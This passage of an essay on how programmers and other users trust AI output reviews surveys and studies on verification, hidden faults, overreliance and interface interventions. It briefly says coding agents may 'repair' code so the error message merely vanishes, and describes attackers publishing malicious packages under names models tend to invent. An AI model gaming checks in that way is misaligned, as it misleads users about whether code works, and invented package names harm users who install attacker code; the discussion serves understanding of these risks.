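All of these surveys probably overstate how attached programmers are to older sources. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow promotes its annual survey mainly on its own website, blog and email list. People who have stopped visiting are less likely to see it, and the number of respondents fell from about 49,000 in 2025 to 31,000 in 2026. But programmers outside Stack Overflow's survey use AI too. Kulesza (2026), in *Results from the 2025 Go Developer Survey*, reports that most of the 5,379 respondents, who use Google's Go language, also used AI tools.

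### Three figures for trust

According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of respondents using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Their trust in the tools fell in 2025, to 33% according to some reports and 29% according to others.

The 33% and 29% figures come from the same question, about how much people trust the accuracy of AI output in their work. Stack Overflow (2025) reports that 3.1% highly trusted it and 29.6% somewhat trusted it, or 33% in total, while 46% distrusted it. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives the 29% figure without explaining it, but it is probably the "somewhat trust" group alone, rounded down.

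The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports a fall from 43% to 33% in a year, while Stack Overflow's article reports a fall from 40% to 29% over the same interval. Comparing the 43% with the 29% exaggerates the fall.

In its retrospective, Stack Overflow attributes part of the drop in trust to a neutral option that it says was new in 2025. That can't be the main explanation, because a neutral option should also reduce distrust, and the company's 2025 press release reported that distrust rose from 31% to 46%. Trust and distrust added up to only 74% in 2024, so some people could apparently choose neither that year too.

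The 2026 survey changed the question. Stack Overflow (2026) asked when people trust AI output, and 14,304 people answered.

| When respondents trust AI output | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
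| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express any trust to get 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before (a third figure for the 2025 survey). The two percentages aren't comparable, because someone who somewhat distrusted AI in 2025 could hold the same view in 2026 and say that they trust it for low-risk tasks only.

The new question is also more useful because it allows for trust that varies with the task, which Lee and See call specificity. The most common answer, that people accept output when they can easily verify it, expresses little trust in the AI because those people are mostly relying on the check.

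### Why programmers use answers they doubt

Part of the gap between use and trust arises because the 33% trust figure includes people who don't use AI. Nearly as many people answered the 2025 question about trust as the one about use. Trust was higher among frequent users, but even among daily users only 49% said they trusted AI. The figure was 30% for weekly users and, given the size of each group, works out to about 12% for everyone else.

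The checking rule explains how this can be sensible. Suppose finding a function in the documentation takes ten minutes and always works. Asking a chatbot and running its code takes one minute, and the code works 60% of the time. When it fails, the programmer sees an error message and goes to the documentation. Trying the chatbot first then takes an average of 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 minutes, half as long as going straight to the documentation. It saves time as long as the code works more than 10% of the time.

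A programmer could therefore say in a survey that they distrust AI and still be right to try it first every time. Use can also rise while trust falls if the tools get faster or easier to reach from the code editor. People who use AI more will also see more of its mistakes, which could lower their trust without making it less worth asking.

The tasks programmers use AI for fit this explanation. In the 2026 survey, 67% used it to write code in areas they knew well, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems customers were already using. Programmers can easily test doubtful code on their own computers, but testing it on a live system could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) adds that about 75% of respondents found AI useful for implementation, where they can compile and test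 the result, compared with 35% for communication.

But the check is not always quick. In 2025, 66% of respondents complained of solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. If a programmer spends 15 minutes trying to repair failing code before opening the documentation, the average time in the example rises from five minutes to eleven, and starting with the documentation would have been faster.

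### Code that runs and is still wrong

The example also assumes that wrong code fails visibly. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 60 are right, 35 fail at once and 5 run but contain a fault that later takes two hours to fix. The average time per question is then 1 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.05 × 120 = 10.5 minutes, slightly more than the documentation takes. A few hidden faults can cancel the time saved, and the programmer will have no reason to connect the lost time with the chatbot.

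Weak tests miss faults in chatbot-written code. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) added about 80 times as many tests to a standard set of 164 programming problems. The share of problems that GPT-4 solved fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of the solutions that had passed the original tests was wrong. Most programmers who paste in a function try it on only one or two inputs, which is a much weaker check than the original tests.

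Security flaws are even harder to find this way, because insecure code usually does what its user wants, just as the reset link built with `random` works for every honest customer. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model wrote less secure code than those without it, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. People who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts wrote code with fewer flaws.

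The experiment was small, and Codex is now obsolete. *Lost at C* (Sandoval et al., 2023), a study from the same period, found a much smaller effect. It had 58 students write a shopping list program in C, and those with an AI assistant introduced serious security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the others. Perry and colleagues' finding of misplaced confidence is more lasting, because running the code gives people no reason to revise that confidence.

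Outdated code produces an error immediately if it calls a function that a newer version of the library has removed. If the maintainers have only marked the function for removal, the code may work for years and then break after an update. *GitChameleon* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write code for a specified version of a Python library. Leading commercial models succeeded on only about half of its 328 problems. Newer models probably do better, but the right code still depends on a version number that many people leave out of their question.

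Testing a chatbot's code can be risky when the chatbot has invented a package name. A package is a bundle of code that programmers download from a public collection. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. Normally the download fails. But when the researchers repeated prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of the names came back in all ten attempts. An attacker can therefore find out which names a model tends to invent and publish malicious packages under them. A programmer who then tests the chatbot's answer will download and run the attacker's code.

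### Errors that readers missed

Many programming questions, such as why one design is faster than another, have no code to run. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions with human answers. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and judged 77% too wordy.

Twelve programmers then compared some of the answers. They preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time and overlooked the misinformation in its answers 39% of the time. They usually recognised obvious errors, but often missed or underestimated errors they could confirm only by running code or reading documentation. Several found the polite, thorough style persuasive.

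The 52% figure comes from an early 2023 version of ChatGPT and is far too high for current models. The 39% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 participants. Still, the participants missed the errors that took the most effort to check, as the checking rule would predict.

### How programmers check now

More recent evidence suggests that experienced programmers check AI-written code closely when they know the project well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study by METR, which evaluates AI systems, followed 16 open-source developers through 246 tasks in early 2025. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Three-quarters said they read every line. They had worked on their projects for years and would have to maintain the code, so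 they were better able to check it than most and had more reason to.

Checking appears less thorough elsewhere. Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* describes an October 2025 survey of more than 1,100 developers. According to the company's press release, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells tools that check code, so it has a commercial interest in reporting such a gap. "Always" is also a demanding standard, since it may be reasonable to skip the check on a one-line change to a private script.

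Coding agents now do much of the checking before the programmer sees any code. These programs use a language model to edit files and run commands, so they can run their code, read the error message and try again until the error disappears. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents used agents of some kind in April 2026, almost twice as many as in the 2025 survey.

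Automatic repair can make a successful run weaker evidence that the code is correct. In the earlier example, 35 of 100 answers failed visibly and five had hidden faults. Suppose an agent repairs all 35, but seven of the repairs only make the error message go away. The programmer now receives 100 pieces of code that run, of which 12 are wrong. Before the repairs, running the code exposed 35 of the 40 bad answers, but it exposes none of the 12 that remain. The programmer gets more correct code than before, but has to find the remaining faults by reading the code, writing new tests or consulting the documentation.

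In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang and colleagues observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed another 99. The developers liked working with coding agents but kept control of the design, and used their own expertise to plan and supervise the work.

Agents can also read documentation themselves, which should help most with new or rarely used software. In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave models access to the documentation of four less common Python libraries. The models' performance improved by 83% to 220%, mostly because of the example code rather than the descriptions. Reading documentation should lead agents to use fewer outdated functions and wrong parameters.

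When an agent reads the documentation for them, programmers still miss some of what they used to learn by reading it themselves. An agent that reads the documentation for `random` may see the warning against using it for security and switch to `secrets`, and the programmer then gets safe code without learning why. If the agent copies the example and overlooks the warning, the programmer gets code that runs and a link to an official page, and both are reasons not to look further. In the 2026 survey, 93% of respondents said it was at least somewhat important that AI tools cite their sources, but the survey's published summary doesn't show how often respondents open those sources.

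## Does experience correct misplaced trust?

When a chatbot's code fails, the programmer usually sees an error message and learns something about the chatbot's reliability. Many other wrong answers cause no visible failure. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that they can't claim a tax refund, they may never find out. People learn only from the errors they discover, so they can use a chatbot for months and still trust it too much.

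### The errors people don't see

If a wrong answer about refunds does as much harm as one about the government office appointment, and checking works as well, then checking is worthwhile when more than 6.25% of answers are wrong.

A user asks 200 such questions and gets 20 wrong answers. They check 50 of the answers, five of which are wrong, and catch four of those errors. They discover one more by chance. Having found five of the 20 errors, they think the chatbot is wrong 2.5% of the time, when the real figure is 10%. Because 2.5% is below the threshold, they stop checking. Over the next 200 questions, they discover perhaps one error, and the chatbot now seems to be right 99.5% of the time.

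The user wrongly counts unchecked answers as right. They found errors in four of the 50 answers they checked, or 8%, which is above the threshold and close to the true rate. Occasional checks can therefore show people roughly how often a chatbot is wrong, if they pick the answers at random and remember how many they checked. A few checks can still mislead them, since about one person in five would find no errors in 20 checks of this chatbot.

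### Learning with and without feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what people learn when nobody tells them the right answers. Students first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student.

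In one experiment, a randomly chosen group of students learned the correct answer after each conversation. Each student's fifth question was one they had already answered correctly and very confidently, so switching to the chatbot's answer was always a mistake. The table shows how many switched.

| | Chatbot right four times | Chatbot wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
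| Students did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students followed a chatbot at least as often when it had always been wrong as when it had always been right, though the difference could easily be due to chance. With feedback, they learned to resist the bad chatbot, but a good record can make a rare error harder to catch. When the chatbot that had always been right gave a wrong answer, it persuaded two-thirds of these students to give up a correct one.

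Feedback helped less when students were unsure about the fifth question. A chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of them with feedback, compared with 89% without it.

These were short conversations with a chatbot that was trying to persuade, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary use. An ordinary chatbot is rarely wrong four times in a row, so its users have fewer errors to learn from. Feedback is also worse outside the laboratory. As Jones and colleagues point out, the results of financial or dietary advice may arrive late, a failed job application has many possible causes, and some historical or political questions never get a clear answer.

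### Trust after a confident mistake

People who do discover errors can become too cautious. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants played 60 rounds of a betting game. In each round, they saw a simulated AI's answer to a made-up question and its confidence as a percentage. They bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right, then learned the result.

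Normally, every answer the AI gave with more than 55% confidence was right. But one group saw five wrong answers in rounds 11 to 15, all with at least 70% confidence. This group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw no such errors. They judged the AI correctly less often (78% against 89%) and earned 4.0 cents per round after the errors instead of 5.2.

Some caution was sensible, because a guide that has failed five times may fail again. But the caution lasted through dozens of rounds in which the percentage was reliable. In a further test with five confident errors, people judged correctly 86% of the time up to round 40 and 90% afterwards, but their average bet barely changed (5.4 and 5.3 cents). They had relearned how to read the percentage but still wouldn't bet much on it. A single confident error had no clear effect on bets.

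Distrust also partly spread from one subject to the other. When the errors affected only maths questions or only trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents for that subject and 0.5 cents for the other.

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) describes a similar pattern in prediction tasks. Learning the outcomes generally raised people's trust and performance over time. But when following the AI made someone's prediction worse, they trusted it less on the next prediction and tended to make a larger error. Feedback can lead people to react too strongly to the latest result. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment received feedback after every case, but they still relied on the AI too much when their trust was high and too little when it was low.

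It is hard to see such reactions in saved conversations, where scrutiny clusters mostly for other reasons, such as the person or the topic.

### Trust over longer periods

Trust can also change when people get no clear evidence about accuracy. Writing, for example, rarely has a right answer that could show whether a model deserves trust. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), 302 people wrote with the help of a language model. Their trust in it rose by an average of 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale, while their confidence in their own ability fell by about the same amount.

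Trust does not always rise with use. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), trust fell over 15 examples, though the trend was no longer clear once the researchers accounted for what they had told people about the model's limitations.

There is little evidence from longer periods. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months. The share using AI every day rose from 52% to 96%. On the hardest of four maths problems, 48% of answers were correct, but people's confidence in those answers was 35 percentage points higher.

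Despite heavy use, this group were still not good judges of hard answers. But each survey had only 21 to 36 participants, some people left and others joined between surveys, and there was no comparison group. The study therefore can't show whether experience made anyone's judgement better or worse.

### How users describe learning when to check

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports an open-ended online survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience of false chatbot answers. Among those who used chatbots, 68% said they had come across false answers, 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure. One respondent wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

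About half of people (49%) said that knowing about errors had not changed their trust, while 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Some described learning from experience. One person had "almost naively" expected right answers and later became more critical, and another had gone back to Google for information. Others had used chatbots without learning from the answers that they could be false, and seem to have lost trust only because the survey showed them an example.

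When asked how often they checked answers, 38% said always, 51% selectively and 11% never. These reported rates of checking are far higher than the click rates in browsing records, perhaps because people overstate how often they check or count judging an answer by eye as checking.

Several people checked when an answer seemed strange or unclear. People who follow this rule can find obvious errors with little effort, but they can't learn about plausible ones from it. They may conclude that wrong answers usually look wrong, because those are the only ones they find.

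### How well people judge their own results

People could also learn from their own results if they knew how good those results were. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had people answer 20 LSAT logic questions, then estimate how many they had got right. In the second of two studies, the researchers offered extra pay for accurate estimates.

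| | Average score | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 |

The first study suggested that AI makes people more overconfident, but it compared AI users with people from an older study. The second study had its own comparison group and doesn't support that conclusion. ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 points, but both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four points.

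The overestimate still matters for checking, because people with ChatGPT thought they had got about 14% of the questions wrong when the true figure was 33%. Their confidence in individual answers was also a weak guide to which ones were wrong. It was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 62% of the time, compared with 61% for people without AI.

People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more in both studies. The correlation was about 0.2, which accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in overestimation. Because people rated their own knowledge, those who overrate what they know about AI may simply also overrate their test scores.

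### When the model changes

What people learn about a chatbot can go out of date when the company replaces the model. Suppose the user with the refund questions has correctly learned that 10% of answers are wrong, and a new version cuts this to 3%. Each three-minute check now saves only 1.4 minutes on average, so they should stop checking. To learn this, they would have to notice that 50 checks now catch about one error instead of four. Someone who stopped using the chatbot before the update would get no evidence that it had improved.

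People can also be too trusting after switching models. Someone who learned to trust Gemini 4 Carbon and then switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, perhaps because it was cheaper or faster, would get about seven times as many errors on tasks like those Kelly and colleagues tested.

A better model may make different mistakes. If it no longer invents references, people who relied on fake references to spot errors lose a useful cue. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* calls for research that follows users through software updates.

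### Training and practice

Training can change how people use AI without much changing how they rate their own abilities. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a workshop on AI improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. The workshop had little effect on students' ratings of their own knowledge and skills, which did not predict how they used the model or how well they did. Schools and employers should therefore judge such courses by whether people catch more errors, not by how confident they feel afterwards.

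The results from Jones and colleagues suggest that practice with feedback can work quickly, since four conversations made a large difference. An employer could give staff typical questions from their work, let them accept or reject a chatbot's answers, then show them which answers were wrong. If 90 minutes of practice led the user in the refund example to check every answer instead of none, the user would save 1.8 minutes per question and recover the practice time after 50 questions.

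However, the practice has to resemble the real work. A practice set with too many chatbot errors could leave people as wary as the players in the betting game, and one with only easy questions could make them too trusting. The set would also need updating whenever the model changed.

### Making people think first

Another approach is to interrupt people before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing" designs, such as making people decide for themselves before they saw the AI's advice, or making them wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But people rated the most effective designs lowest, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited more.

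In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, all participants answered before seeing any advice. The researchers compared plain advice with three variations: a reminder to verify the information, highlighting on uncertain words, and an explanation without the final answer. The table shows the LSAT results, counting only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Type of advice | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
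|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and leaving out the answer each made people resist wrong advice more often, but people also seemed to follow correct advice less often. On these figures, leaving out the answer leads to more good decisions only if the advice is right in fewer than about 70% of disagreements, and highlighting does so only if it is right in fewer than about 56%. If the advice is right in more than about 70%, both would do more harm than good, assuming the two kinds of mistake are equally bad.

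The increase in underreliance was clearer when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Leaving the final figure out of the advice raised the share who resisted bad advice from 15% to 43%, but lowered the share who moved towards good advice from 91% to 67%. People also spent nearly twice as long on advice without the figure, relative to the time they had taken over their first estimate.

The reminder added almost no time and was the only variation that clearly improved reliance for the LSAT questions, but it did not clearly improve it for the bean estimates. Each person answered only two questions of each kind. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a message that appears under every answer.

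An assistant could instead interrupt people only when their trust is too high or too low. Srinivasan and Thomason tested one that gave reasons for its advice when a person's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Adding a pause when trust was high reduced overreliance, but pauses did not help with underreliance. The timing of these interventions depended on people rating their trust after every question, which few users would put up with in everyday use.
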